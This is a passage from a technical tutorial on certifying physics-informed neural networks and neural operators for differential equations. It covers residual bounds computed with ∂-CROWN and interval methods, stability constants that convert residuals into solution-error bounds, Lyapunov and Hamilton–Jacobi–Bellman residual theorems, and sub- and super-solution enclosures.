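$$\max_x |\hat u(0,x)-u_0(x)|^2 \le \delta_0, \qquad \max_t |\hat u(t,\pm1)|^2 \le \delta_b, \qquad \max_{t,x} |R(t,x)|^2 \le \varepsilon.$$

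They limit the initial error, the boundary error and the residual. For other equations, the boundary condition may also involve a derivative of $\hat u$.

Leaving out a condition can let a useless network pass. The function $\hat u = 0$ has zero residual and correct boundary values, but it differs from the initial profile by up to 1. The frozen profile from the background section satisfies the initial and boundary conditions but fails the residual condition.

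Each inequality bounds a squared residual, so a tolerance of 0.0001 allows a residual of 0.01. A program can check these inequalities because none of them involves the true solution. Showing that they keep $\hat u$ close to that solution requires a separate argument.

### ∂-CROWN on the Burgers equation

The initial and boundary conditions contain no derivatives here, so ordinary CROWN bounds on $\hat u$ are enough. For the residual, ∂-CROWN first uses the derivative recursions to bound $\hat u$, $\hat u_t$, $\hat u_x$ and $\hat u_{xx}$ over a box by linear functions of $t$ and $x$. The product $\hat u\,\hat u_x$ then needs a McCormick bound.

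Suppose $\hat u$ lies in $[0.2, 0.4]$ and $\hat u_x$ in $[-1, -0.5]$ on some box. One of the McCormick upper bounds is $\hat u\,\hat u_x \le -\hat u + 0.4\,\hat u_x + 0.4$, which gives

$$R \le \hat u_t - \hat u + 0.4\,\hat u_x + 0.4 - \nu\,\hat u_{xx}.$$

As in CROWN, the sign of each coefficient determines whether the upper or lower linear bound replaces $\hat u$ or its derivative. This substitution gives a linear function of $t$ and $x$ to maximise over the box.

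Cancellation makes this hard near the steep front that forms at $x = 0$. Around $t = 0.5$ the true solution there is close to $-\tanh(x/2\nu)$, for which $u\,u_x$ and $\nu\,u_{xx}$ both reach about 60 and cancel. Proving that the residual stays below 0.3 therefore means bounding their difference to within half a percent of either term's peak.

Bounds computed over the whole domain at once are far too loose, so the program splits the domain into boxes. It evaluates the residual at random points to estimate the true range, then repeatedly picks the box whose certified bounds exceed that range the most, cuts it into four, and bounds each piece. The samples affect only the order of splitting, so a poor estimate can slow the program but cannot make the final bound wrong.

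With this greedy rule, ∂-CROWN reached its bound of 13 on the squared residual in 10,000 seconds, while splitting the domain uniformly gave a much looser bound of 151 in about the same time.

### Results on four equations

To get a more useful bound than 13, Eiras and colleagues ran the program much longer, with two million splits for each residual, on a laptop with a ten-core M1 Max processor. They certified PINNs for four equations, including the Schrödinger equation, which describes a quantum system; the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how phases separate in an alloy; and the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how a contaminant spreads through groundwater and partly sticks to the soil.

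| Equation | Hidden layers × neurons | Largest squared residual, 10,000 samples | Largest squared residual, 1,000,000 samples | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion-sorption | 7 × 40 | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

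The initial and boundary conditions were much easier to certify. For Burgers' equation, each took under two minutes, and the bounds show that the network is within 0.0017 of the initial profile and within 0.001 of zero at both ends.

The certified bounds are within 2 percent of the sampled maximum for Allen–Cahn and diffusion-sorption, but six or seven times the sampled maximum for the other two equations. The enclosures are not tighter for the first two equations. The gap for Allen–Cahn is 0.08, about the same as for Burgers, but it is small relative to Allen–Cahn's large residual.

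The Burgers bound would improve slowly with more time. Between the 10,000-second run and the full run, the number of splits grew by a factor of 15, and the excess over the sampled maximum, after taking square roots, fell by a factor of 19. This roughly matches the rule that the excess of a linear relaxation shrinks with the square of the box's width, since 15 times as many boxes in two dimensions are about a quarter as wide. At that rate, getting within 10 percent of the sampled maximum would take about six weeks.

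These running times are hard to justify for a single PINN. Training the Burgers network took 13 minutes. A classical solver takes about a minute on the diffusion-sorption equation, so it could solve the equation about 40,000 times in the 28 days spent on the certificate. The 2024 results are best read as showing that such certificates are possible.

Training can help certification, as it did for Lyapunov functions. Eiras and colleagues also certified a Burgers network trained adversarially, with five gradient steps before every update to move each collocation point towards a larger residual. In the same 280,000 seconds, the certified bound on the squared residual was 0.024, compared with 0.103 without adversarial training. But the bound on the initial error rose from $2.6\cdot10^{-6}$ to $8.2\cdot10^{-6}$, and they could not train stably with this method on the Schrödinger equation.

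### The spike that 10,000 samples missed

The diffusion-sorption network came from PDEBench, a published benchmark. Its largest squared residual was 0.0011 over 10,000 random samples but 21.09 over a million. The certified upper bound is 21.34, so the true maximum is at most about 1% above the largest sampled value.

Suppose the residual is large on a hundred-thousandth of the domain. Then 10,000 samples will all miss that region about 90 percent of the time, while a million samples will almost certainly hit it. If the region were a thousand times smaller, a million samples would all miss it 99 percent of the time. A tester who stops at a million samples cannot tell which case applies.

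The spike is probably near the corner where $t = 0$ and $x = 0$. The initial concentration is 0 and the concentration at that boundary is 1, so the true solution jumps at the corner and any continuous network has to change steeply nearby. Because of this jump, two of the paper's other certificates, an initial error of zero and a boundary error of at most 0.033, can't both hold right up to the corner, so at least one of the checks must leave out a neighbourhood of it.

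### Worst-case and average residuals

A training loss is an average, so a narrow spike in the residual barely affects it. A squared residual of 21 on a hundred-thousandth of the domain adds only 0.0002 to the mean. Smaller gaps between the average and worst-case residual are common. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on numerical methods, trains a PINN for $-u'' = f$ on $[0,1]$ with 50 collocation points, where the root-mean-square residual is about 0.019. An interval enclosure over 10,000 subintervals proves a worst-case bound of 0.077, about four times as large.

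A program can also certify averages by enclosing the integral instead of estimating it from samples. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) do this with AdaQuad in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*. On each box, AdaQuad computes lower and upper bounds on $|R|^p$ for a chosen power $p$, multiplies them by the box's volume and sums the results. With $p = 2$, the square root of the integral is the $L^2$ norm.

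For example, take $R(x) = x$ on $[0,1]$, where the integral of $R^2$ is $\tfrac13$. With two equal boxes, $R^2$ lies in $[0, 0.25]$ and $[0.25, 1]$, so the integral lies in $[0.125, 0.625]$. With four boxes it lies in $[0.219, 0.469]$, which is half as wide.

AdaQuad borrows its splitting rule from finite-element methods. In each round it splits enough boxes to account for a fixed fraction $\theta$ of the total gap between the upper and lower bounds. If splitting cuts the gap on those boxes to a fraction $\rho$ of what it was, the total gap shrinks at least by the factor

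$$q = 1 - \theta(1-\rho).$$

If $\theta = \rho = \tfrac12$, then $q = \tfrac34$, and 30 rounds shrink the gap by a factor of more than 5,000. Later rounds take longer because there are more boxes.

Gründler and colleagues tested this on a PINN for an equation of the form $\Delta u = f$ on the unit square, where $\Delta u$ is the sum of the two second derivatives. The true solution is a smooth wavefront, $\tanh(x+y-1)$. The gap shrank geometrically, as predicted, although for residuals they cut the boxes in a simpler way that has no proved $\rho$. The bounds are valid with either method of cutting. Their theorem for residuals covers linear equations up to second order, which excludes the Burgers equation, but the same enclosures could handle the extra product in that equation.

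A worst-case bound on the residual always implies an average one. The Burgers domain has area 2, so if the squared residual is at most 0.103 everywhere, its integral is at most 0.206. A small integral doesn't guarantee a small worst-case residual, because the residual can still have a tall, narrow spike.

Average bounds are also easier to certify. If the bound on the squared residual is still 13 on a box that covers a millionth of the domain, the worst-case bound is at least 13, but that box adds only about 0.00001 to the bound on the mean. Average bounds are therefore useful for solutions with steep fronts, and many theorems that convert a residual into a solution error use integral norms. But only a worst-case bound rules out a local failure like the one in the diffusion-sorption network. An average residual is weak evidence for a prediction at one particular place, such as the concentration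 at a well.

### Speed, order and dimension since 2024

The largest reported speedups are for neural operators rather than PINNs. A neural operator takes a whole function as input, such as a forcing term or an initial profile, and returns a whole solution, so one trained model serves many problems. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) extends the three conditions to these models. It fixes one input function, so the output depends only on position and time, as with a PINN.

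Hsiang and colleagues use Fourier neural operators, whose layers integrate their input against a kernel made of sines and cosines. To differentiate such an integral, the program differentiates the kernel, which is known exactly. It still needs the chain rule for the activation functions. Hsiang and colleagues also bound the numerical integration error so that the enclosure contains the true integral.

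They then use plain intervals on a very fine partition. For problems in one variable, the partition has $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) cells, each so narrow that the dependency problem causes only a tiny overestimate. One pass gives both a worst-case and an $L^2$ bound. The table lists unsquared residuals on domains of size 1, so the $L^2$ norm is also the root-mean-square residual.

| Equation (number of variables) | Worst-case bound | $L^2$ bound | Time |
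|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (1) | 0.111 | 0.055 | 29 s |
| Helmholtz (1) | 0.283 | 0.118 | 38 s |
| Poisson (2) | 2.94 | 0.849 | 533 s |
| Burgers (2) | – | 0.270 | 378 s |

The bounds are tight. For the one-variable Poisson equation, the upper and lower bounds on the largest residual differ by only 0.00001, so the residual of 0.11 comes from the model's error rather than from loose bounds.

The difference between six minutes and three days for Burgers, a factor of over 700, can't be treated as a speedup because the problems differ too much. Hsiang and colleagues used a data-centre graphics processor, a B300, instead of a laptop. Their models have one or two Fourier layers, whereas the Burgers PINN that took three days has eight hidden layers, and enclosures loosen with depth. Their viscosity is also three times higher, which makes the front less steep, and for Burgers they report only the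 weaker $L^2$ bound. They don't compare their method with ∂-CROWN on a common problem. These results suggest that shallow models of smooth solutions can now be certified in minutes on a large graphics processor, while the deep PINNs of 2024 may still take days.

The gain in derivative order is clearer, from second derivatives in the work of Eiras and colleagues to fourth derivatives in that of Hsiang and colleagues. Hsiang and colleagues test their method on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system with a $u_{xxxx}$ term. They train a model to advance the solution by 0.1 time units, run it for 25 steps by feeding each output back in as input, and certify the residual after every step.

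The residual stays below 10 for eight steps. Between steps 9 and 11 it climbs from about $10^1$ to about $10^5$, because the predicted solution develops sharp features that the fourth derivative magnifies. The upper and lower bounds on the largest residual stay within 4 percent of each other throughout, so the rise is due to a failure of the model rather than loose bounds.

None of these results goes beyond two variables, counting time as one. Eiras and colleagues considered larger problems, including the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but found neither trained models nor usable training code. Fine partitions alone won't scale to such problems, since the 16,384 cells per side used for the two-variable Poisson equation would require $4.4\cdot10^{12}$ cells in three variables.

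Another option is to restrict the model. Anwer and colleagues certify PINNs built from piecewise-linear functions on a mesh. The residual then comes from a finite system of equations, and the method does not need to enclose any network derivatives. They prove that their method gives no certificate for an ordinary PINN trained only at sampled points.

### Choosing a tolerance

Multiplying the Burgers equation by 100 changes neither its solutions nor the network, but it multiplies the squared residual by 10,000. We therefore need to know the scale of the equation to interpret a residual tolerance. Eiras and colleagues warn that residuals of different equations are not directly comparable, so we can't use the table of four certified bounds to rank the four networks.

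One remedy is to compare the residual with the terms of the equation. In the Allen–Cahn equation, the reaction term $5u(u^2-1)$ is at most about 1.92 in absolute value for $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. The unsquared residual reached 3.28 at a sampled point, so the network violates the equation there by more than the reaction term's maximum size.

Even the figure for diffusion-sorption was less reassuring than it looked. A squared residual of 0.0011 corresponds to a residual of about 0.033, which is large compared with the concentration's average rate of change. The concentration rises from 0 to at most 1 over 500 time units, so that average is at most 0.002, though the concentration changes much faster at the start.

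For Burgers' equation, the certified residual of 0.32 is about a fifth of the largest value of $u\,u_x$ at time zero (1.57), but only half a percent of the value of $u\,u_x$ at the front. A single tolerance for the whole domain is therefore strict in some places and lax in others. Using separate tolerances for different regions would fix this, and branch-and-bound could handle it without new theory.

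Where the mathematics allows it, a better way to choose the residual tolerance is to start from the accuracy wanted in the solution. For the Poisson equation $-u'' = a$ on an interval of length 1 with exact boundary values, the solution error is at most an eighth of the largest residual. An accuracy of 0.01 therefore allows a residual of up to 0.08, and the certified bound of 0.11 is slightly too large. The Helmholtz equation of Hsiang and colleagues is close to resonance, where small disturbances have large effects, and its guaranteed error is about 64 times the residual bound. Guaranteeing the same accuracy would require a residual below 0.00016, which is 500 times stricter than for the Poisson equation.

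Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, let the user state the tolerance directly as a width around the solution. Their method applies to ordinary differential equations of the form $u' = f(t,u)$. After training $\hat u$, they train two more networks whose outputs lie between 0 and the chosen width. They add one output to $\hat u$ to get an upper function and subtract the other to get a lower one. They then need interval arithmetic only to prove that the residual $u' - f(t,u)$ is never negative for the upper function and never positive for the lower one. If the two functions also start on either side of the initial value, the true solution lies between them.

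For $u' = -u$, raising $\hat u$ by a constant $w$ raises the residual by $w$, so the upper function passes if the residual of $\hat u$ never falls below $-w$. For $u' = -100u$ the limit is $-100w$, so the same width around the solution allows a residual 100 times larger.

Computing time also limits the choice of tolerance. For the Burgers network, a sampled point violates any tolerance below 0.018 on the squared residual. Tolerances of 0.103 or more are proved, and the values in between remain open. Eiras and colleagues ran their program for a fixed number of splits and reported the bound it reached. A user who needs only a particular tolerance can set it in advance and run ordinary branch-and-bound, which stops once it has proved the claim.

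## What a residual bound says about the solution error

A certified residual bound proves that a network nearly satisfies its equation. Users usually want to know how far the network is from the true solution, and that distance depends on the equation as well as the residual. As the Poisson and Helmholtz examples showed, the same residual can allow a tiny error for one equation and a large one for another.

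The missing premise is a stability property of the equation. There must be a constant $C$ such that, for every candidate $\hat u$,

$$\|\hat u - u\| \;\le\; C\,\|\text{residual of } \hat u\|,$$

where the residual includes any mismatch in the initial and boundary conditions. (Stability here refers to the effect of small errors in the equation, whereas a stable controller is one that returns the state to rest.) *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* makes this condition an explicit hypothesis. Bounding the residual is then a computation about one network, while finding $C$ is a piece of mathematics that serves every network trained on that equation.

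### Error growth in ordinary differential equations

Suppose $\hat u$ approximates the solution of $u' = f(u)$ and its residual $R = \hat u' - f(\hat u)$ is at most $\delta$ in absolute value. Subtracting the two equations shows that the error $e = \hat u - u$ satisfies

$$e' = f(\hat u) - f(u) + R.$$

If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$, then $|e|$ grows at a rate of at most $L|e| + \delta$. Grönwall's inequality turns this into

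$$|e(t)| \;\le\; e^{Lt}|e(0)| + \delta\,\frac{e^{Lt}-1}{L}.$$

With $L = 5$ and $t = 2$, the exponential factor is about 22,000, which *Rigorous Error Certification* concedes makes the bound practically useless. In its experiment on the Van der Pol oscillator over one time unit, the paper splits the time interval into short subintervals and recomputes the growth constants on each. The certified error bound is 0.017 for the least stiff version of the system, compared with an actual error of about 0.0003, and 0.23 for the stiffest, compared with about 0.0012.

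A Lipschitz constant measures how fast $f$ changes, regardless of whether the change drives solutions apart or pulls them together. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, use a one-sided constant $\mu$ instead, defined by

$$(f(a)-f(b))\cdot(a-b) \;\le\; \mu\,|a-b|^2.$$

The same bound holds with $\mu$ in place of $L$. Unlike $L$, $\mu$ can be negative, in which case the error never exceeds $|e(0)| + \delta/|\mu|$. For example, the closed loop $\dot x = x - 2\tanh x$ on $[-0.5, 0.5]$ has $L = 1$ and $\mu = -0.573$. If the network has no error at the initial state, the Lipschitz bound after 10 time units is about $22{,}000\,\delta$, while the one-sided bound is at most $1.75\,\delta$.

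For a system of equations, $\mu$ can be the largest eigenvalue of the symmetrised Jacobian of $f$ over a region. Enclosures already bound this kind of quantity for contraction metrics. The region must contain the true trajectory, which is not known in advance, but this is guaranteed if a tube around $\hat u$, with the error bound as its radius, stays strictly inside the region. To leave the region, the true solution would first have to leave the tube while both trajectories were still in the region, and the error bound rules this out.

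Huseynov and colleagues compare the one-sided and Lipschitz bounds on a planar system that spirals outwards. The rotation does not change the distance between two solutions, but it adds 6 to the Lipschitz constant. The final error is 0.0386, the one-sided bound is 0.0601 and the Lipschitz bound is about 22.7. One-sided bounds can still be loose. In a linear system with 96 variables, whose decay rates range from 1 to 10,000, the bound is over 5,000 times the true error because it uses $\mu = -1$, set by the slowest decay rate, for every variable.

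The one-sided bound also works as a training penalty. On an unstable oscillating system, Huseynov and colleagues continued training the same network in three ways. The final error was 0.00057 with the one-sided penalty, 0.0044 with the ordinary loss and 0.0098 with a penalty based on the Lipschitz constant.

*Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) uses a Lipschitz constant to derive an upper bound on a PINN's solution error for ordinary differential equations. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) uses the characteristic roots of linear equations. If no root has a positive real part, its bound grows only as a power of $t$. But the paper takes the maximum residual from a fine grid of sampled times, so the bound is rigorous only if an enclosure replaces the sampled maximum.

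### Elliptic, parabolic and other partial differential equations

For the Poisson equation $\Delta u = f$ in $n$ variables, a parabola supplies the constant. Suppose the residual is at most $\delta$, the boundary error is at most $b$, and the domain fits in a ball of radius $r$ around the origin. The function $e + \delta|x|^2/(2n)$ has Laplacian $R + \delta \ge 0$, so its maximum is on the boundary. Therefore

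$$e(x) \;\le\; b + \frac{r^2}{2n}\,\delta,$$

and the same argument applies to $-e$. On the unit square the factor is $\tfrac18$. The result extends to $\Delta u + cu = f$ with $c \le 0$. The Helmholtz equation has $c > 0$, which is how it can come close to resonance.

For the heat equation $u_t = \alpha\Delta u$, the error at time $t$ is at most $t\delta$ plus the larger of the initial and boundary errors. The error can grow linearly with time but not exponentially.

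*Rigorous Error Certification* tests these constants on problems with known solutions, so that the verifier can also enclose the error directly. The networks have a single hidden layer of 1,600 neurons.

| Equation | Certified residual | Error bound from the residual | Error enclosed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (2 space variables) | 0.0321 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
| Heat (1 space variable) | 0.0032 | 0.0035 | 0.0027 |
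| Wave (1 space variable) | 0.000072 | 0.00066 | 0.00025 |

All three bounds are within a factor of three of the directly enclosed error. The paper gives 0.00047 for the wave equation, but its proof omits a factor of $\sqrt2$ when converting energy into displacement. The table includes the correction. The wave equation also needs more certificates because its bound depends on derivatives of the initial and boundary errors.

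The paper's bound of 0.187 for the Burgers equation has a more serious problem. Its proof wrongly assumes that the error satisfies a Burgers equation with the residual as a source. Subtracting the two equations leaves an extra term, $(ue)_x$, which lets the mean square error grow wherever the solution slopes downwards. At the steep front for $\nu = 0.01/\pi$, the slope is about $-150$, which gives an exponential growth rate of about 75 per unit time and makes an estimate of this type useless after a tenth of a time unit.

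A different norm rescues the argument. If $\hat u$ and $u$ are both periodic, the difference of the two equations is

$$e_t + \big(\tfrac12(\hat u+u)\,e\big)_x - \nu e_{xx} = R.$$

Multiplying the error equation by the sign of $e$ and integrating over a period removes the second term, and viscosity can only reduce the integral of $|e|$. So the mean absolute error grows at a rate no greater than the mean absolute residual. The network in the paper is periodic by construction and has certified bounds of 0.124 on the residual and 0.0085 on the initial error, so its mean absolute error at time 1 is at most 0.133. This bound doesn't limit the error at any one position, and the error could be much larger near the front.

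Other equations need their own arguments. In a second paper also titled *Certified machine learning*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) apply an upper bound to the transport, heat, Navier–Stokes and Klein–Gordon equations.

### The Lyapunov equation

A Lyapunov function can also be the solution of a differential equation. Choose a function $\omega$ that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, such as $|x|^2$, and require

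$$DV(x)\cdot f(x) = -\omega(x), \qquad V(0) = 0,$$

where $DV$ is the gradient of $V$ and $\dot x = f(x)$ is the closed loop. The decrease condition only asks for $\dot V < 0$, whereas this equation prescribes the rate. If trajectories converge to the origin and the integral is finite, the solution is

$$V(x) = \int_0^\infty \omega(x(t))\,dt,$$

the total amount of $\omega$ that the trajectory from $x$ accumulates.

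For an approximation $\hat V$ with $\hat V(0) = 0$, the residual is $r = D\hat V\cdot f + \omega$. Liu proves that if $|r(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\omega(x)$ for some $\varepsilon < 1$ at every state of a forward invariant set inside the region of attraction, then

$$|\hat V(x) - V(x)| \;\le\; \varepsilon V(x) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\hat V(x).$$

The proof is short. Along a trajectory, $\hat V$ changes at the rate $-\omega + r$. Integrating from time zero to infinity, and using the fact that $\hat V$ tends to zero as the state does, gives

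$$\hat V(x) = V(x) - \int_0^\infty r(x(t))\,dt.$$

The integral of $|r|$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the integral of $\omega$, or $\varepsilon V(x)$, which gives the first inequality. That inequality implies $V \le \hat V/(1-\varepsilon)$, which gives the second inequality, whose bound doesn't involve the unknown $V$.

The stability premise here is that trajectories converge. Without it, even a zero residual does not bound the solution error. For $\dot x = x$ and $\omega = x^2$, the function $\hat V = -x^2/2$ satisfies the equation exactly, although every trajectory except the one at the origin diverges.

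### Why the residual bound must be relative

A bound of the form $|r| \le \delta$, the same everywhere, is not enough. A trajectory takes infinitely long to reach the origin, so a residual that fades too slowly can accumulate without limit. Liu gives the example $\dot x = -x$ with $\omega = x^2$ on $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and the residual

$$r(x) = \frac{\delta\ln 2}{|\ln|x||}, \qquad r(0)=0.$$

The function $r$ is continuous and never exceeds $\delta$. But $|x|$ shrinks like $e^{-t}$, so along a trajectory $r$ falls only like $1/t$, and its integral over time is infinite.

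No continuously differentiable $\hat V$ can have exactly this residual, since $D\hat V\cdot f$ has to shrink at least in proportion to $|x|$. A small change makes the example realisable. Let $r = \delta$ for $|x| \ge \eta$ and $r = \delta(x/\eta)^2$ closer in. Then the error outside the inner interval is

$$V(x) - \hat V(x) = \delta\big(\ln(|x|/\eta) + \tfrac12\big),$$

which exceeds any given number if $\eta$ is small enough. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the error at $x = 0.5$ is 0.136. The true value is 0.125, so $\hat V$ is negative there. This $\hat V$ has a slope of about 10,000 near the origin, which an ordinary trained network is unlikely to have, but the uniform bound doesn't exclude it.

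For well-behaved networks, the practical difficulty is near the equilibrium. With $\omega = x^2$ and a residual bound of $\delta = 0.01$, the residual may exceed $\omega$ wherever $|x| < 0.1$, so $\hat V$ may rise there. A relative bound requires the residual to vanish along with $\omega$, which leaves no slack at the origin. Liu handles this by bounding the second derivatives of $r$.

### Lyapunov decrease as half of a residual bound

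The upper side of $|r| \le \varepsilon\omega$, which is $r \le \varepsilon\omega$, is the earlier decrease condition $\dot{\hat V} \le -(1-\varepsilon)\,\omega$ in another form. So verifying decrease also verifies a one-sided residual bound, even if $\hat V$ was not trained to solve an equation. The upper side also gives $\hat V \ge (1-\varepsilon)V$, so $\hat V$ is positive away from the origin. The lower side, $r \ge -\varepsilon\omega$, limits how fast $\hat V$ can fall. A faster fall would not harm stability, but it would make $\hat V$ too large as an estimate of $V$.

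Liu assumes in this corollary that the origin is asymptotically stable, and the unstable example $\dot x = x$ shows why the assumption is needed. To prove stability instead of assuming it, one has to check separately that $\hat V$ is positive and work on a sublevel set, as in the usual Lyapunov theorem.

For $\dot x = x - 2\tanh x$ with $\hat V = x^2/2$ and $\omega = x^2$, the residual is $2x^2 - 2x\tanh x$, and

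$$\frac{r(x)}{\omega(x)} = 2\Big(1 - \frac{\tanh x}{x}\Big).$$

The ratio tends to zero at the origin and increases with $|x|$. On $[-1,1]$ its maximum is 0.477, so $\varepsilon = 0.477$ and $\dot{\hat V} \le -0.523x^2$, the same quadratic bound that the secant gave earlier. Since $r$ is never negative, $\hat V$ underestimates $V$. At $x = 1$, by the theorem, $V$ lies between 0.5 and 0.956, and numerical integration gives 0.704.

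The ratio reaches 1 at $x \approx 1.915$, the next equilibrium, where the decrease condition fails. The true $V$ tends to infinity there because trajectories that start closer to the equilibrium stay near it longer. Any $\hat V$ that stays finite at the boundary of a region of attraction must therefore have a relative error close to 1 near that boundary. Zubov's equation avoids this problem because its solution tends to 1 at the boundary.

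Scaling also affects the two claims differently. Multiplying $\hat V$ by 1.313 does not change the stability conclusion, but it centers the residual's range on zero and lowers $\varepsilon$ from 0.477 to 0.313. A large $\varepsilon$ is therefore a poor reason to reject a Lyapunov function, and matters only when the numerical value of $V$ is needed.

### Pendulum results and the cost of control

In optimal control, the value does matter. Consider $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where the controller chooses $u$ to minimise the total cost

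$$J = \int_0^\infty \big(Q(x) + u^\top R(x)\,u\big)\,dt.$$

$Q$ penalises distance from the origin, and the positive definite matrix $R$ penalises effort. The smallest achievable cost from each state, $V^*(x)$, solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation

$$Q + DV\cdot f - \tfrac14\,DV\,g\,R^{-1}g^\top DV^\top = 0.$$

An approximation $\hat V$ also yields a controller, $\hat u = -\tfrac12R^{-1}g^\top D\hat V^\top$. Liu shows that if the residual of $\hat V$ is at most $\varepsilon Q$ in absolute value on a suitable sublevel set, then $\hat V$ is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$, and the controller's cost satisfies

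$$J(x,\hat u) \;\le\; \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,V^*(x).$$

The extra cost, called the optimality gap, is therefore at most a fraction $2\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ of the optimal cost.

Under $\hat u$, the function $\hat V$ falls at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as fast as cost accumulates, so $J(x,\hat u) \le \hat V/(1-\varepsilon)$. Under any other stabilising control, completing the square shows that $\hat V$ falls at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as fast as cost accumulates, so $\hat V \le (1+\varepsilon)V^*$. Together, these bounds give the optimality gap. The theorem proves convergence from the fall of $\hat V$, given that $\hat V$ is positive near the origin and bounded below on the set, so it doesn't need to assume that the closed loop is stable.

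The gap bound is valid but can be very loose. For $\dot x = x + u$ with $Q = x^2$ and $R = 1$, the optimal cost is $V^* = (1+\sqrt2)x^2 \approx 2.414x^2$. Taking $\hat V = 2.5x^2$ gives a residual of $-0.25x^2$, so $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and the bound guarantees that the extra cost is at most 67 percent, while the actual extra cost is 0.1 percent. Near the optimum, the extra cost grows with the square of the controller error, but the bound grows roughly linearly in $\varepsilon$.

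Liu certified both equations for an inverted pendulum on $[-1,1]^2$, with $\omega$ and $Q$ equal to $|x|^2$. The networks have one hidden layer with random, fixed weights, and a least-squares fit determines the output weights. α,β-CROWN checked the residual bound for a given $\varepsilon$, and bisection found the smallest $\varepsilon$ that passed.

| Hidden neurons | $\varepsilon$, Lyapunov | Time | $\varepsilon$, HJB | Time |
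|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.6\cdot10^{-3}$ | 23 s | $1.3\cdot10^{-3}$ | 27 s |
| 200 | $9.5\cdot10^{-5}$ | 32 s | $2.2\cdot10^{-3}$ | 28 s |
| 400 | $3.3\cdot10^{-5}$ | 120 s | $2.2\cdot10^{-4}$ | 132 s |
| 800 | $1.8\cdot10^{-5}$ | 487 s | $1.4\cdot10^{-4}$ | 654 s |

The HJB bound of $2.2\cdot10^{-4}$ guarantees a controller within 0.044 percent of the optimal cost. The 400-neuron runs used one data-centre graphics processor. Doubling the network to 800 neurons takes four to five times as long and reduces $\varepsilon$ by less than half. Adding neurons doesn't always tighten the bound, since the HJB bound got worse between 100 and 200 neurons.

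These error bounds hold only on a sublevel set of $\hat V$ that fits inside the square. The theorem for the Lyapunov equation needs a forward invariant set, and the pendulum can leave the square. For example, at an angle of 1 with positive velocity, the angle keeps growing. Judging by the linearised system, the sublevel set for the Lyapunov problem covers roughly 30 percent of the square. The method is also still low-dimensional, and Liu describes verification in higher dimensions as challenging.

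### Trapping the solution between two functions

Tanaka and Yatabe avoid stability constants altogether for a single equation $u' = f(t,u)$. Of the two functions in their certificate, the lower one, $\underline u$, is called a sub-solution and has a residual that is never positive. The upper one, $\overline u$, is called a super-solution and has a residual that is never negative. The true solution stays between them because it would have to cross one of them to escape. Suppose the residual of $\overline u$ is strictly positive and the solution touches $\overline u$ from below for the first time. At that moment the two have the same value, so $\overline u$ is rising faster than $u$. But then $u$ must have been above $\overline u$ just before, which contradicts its being the first contact. The full proof handles a zero residual by adding a tiny growing margin to $\overline u$. (It establishes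 that some solution lies in between. If $f$ is Lipschitz in $u$, there is only one.)

The equation's stability still matters, but the two functions adapt to it along the actual solution. The first test problem is the logistic equation $u' = u(1-u/2)$ with $u(0) = 0.5$ on $[0,10]$. For $u$ between 0.5 and 2, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the one-sided constant is 0.5, so the two exponential bounds allow a small initial error to grow by factors of about 22,000 and 148. The error actually grows by at most a third, because solutions separate only while $u$ is below 1 and converge afterwards. A super-solution can account for this change, while a bound based on a single constant applies the worst growth rate over the whole interval.

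After 300 rounds of training, at least 98 percent of runs passed verification with a maximum width of $2^{-6} \approx 0.016$ on each side. At half that width, 13 to 25 percent passed, depending on the number of layers, and at a quarter of it, none did. Verification takes a few seconds, while training the two bounding functions takes 3 to 15 minutes. Ordinary PINN training on this easy equation often converged to a wrong solution, so a check that needs no reference solution is useful.

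The method can also certify bounds on when a solution blows up. The solution of $u' = t^2 + u^2$ with $u(0) = 0$ blows up shortly after $t = 2$. Tanaka and Yatabe write $u = \varphi/(2-t)$, which removes most of the steepness, and train the two functions for $\varphi$ up to $t = 1.9375$. The verified super-solution is finite up to that time, so the solution blows up later. The sub-solution has reached 14.893 at that time. Since $u' \ge u^2$, the solution must blow up within another $1/14.893 \approx 0.067$ time units, so the blow-up time is between 1.9375 and 2.005.

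This works because solutions of a single first-order equation can't cross. In a system they can circle around each other, so the componentwise version needs extra conditions on $f$. Many elliptic and parabolic equations also have a comparison principle, and the parabola in the Poisson argument is in effect a super-solution for the error. The published experiments cover only ordinary differential equations.

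### Lower bounds on the error

When an upper bound on the error is large, the network may be bad or the bound may be loose. A lower bound can distinguish the two. Huseynov and colleagues derive one from a constant $\ell$ that satisfies the one-sided inequality in the opposite direction:

$$|e(t)| \;\ge\; e^{\ell t}|e(0)| - \delta\,\frac{e^{\ell t}-1}{\ell}.$$

For the spiralling system, this gives a lower bound of 0.0330, so the true error of 0.0386 is certified to lie between 0.0330 and 0.0601. Reducing the upper bound below 0.0330 would require a better network, not just a sharper analysis.

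The lower bound is useful mainly when solutions separate and the network starts with a noticeable error. Many PINNs satisfy the initial condition exactly by construction, so $e(0) = 0$, the right-hand side is never positive, and the bound gives no information. This is because the formula uses a limit on the size of the residual, and that limit also allows a residual of zero and no error.

For a linear system $x' = Ax + g(t)$, the sign and direction of the residual give more:

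$$x(t) - \hat x(t) = e^{At}\big(x(0)-\hat x(0)\big) - \int_0^t e^{A(t-s)}R(s)\,ds.$$

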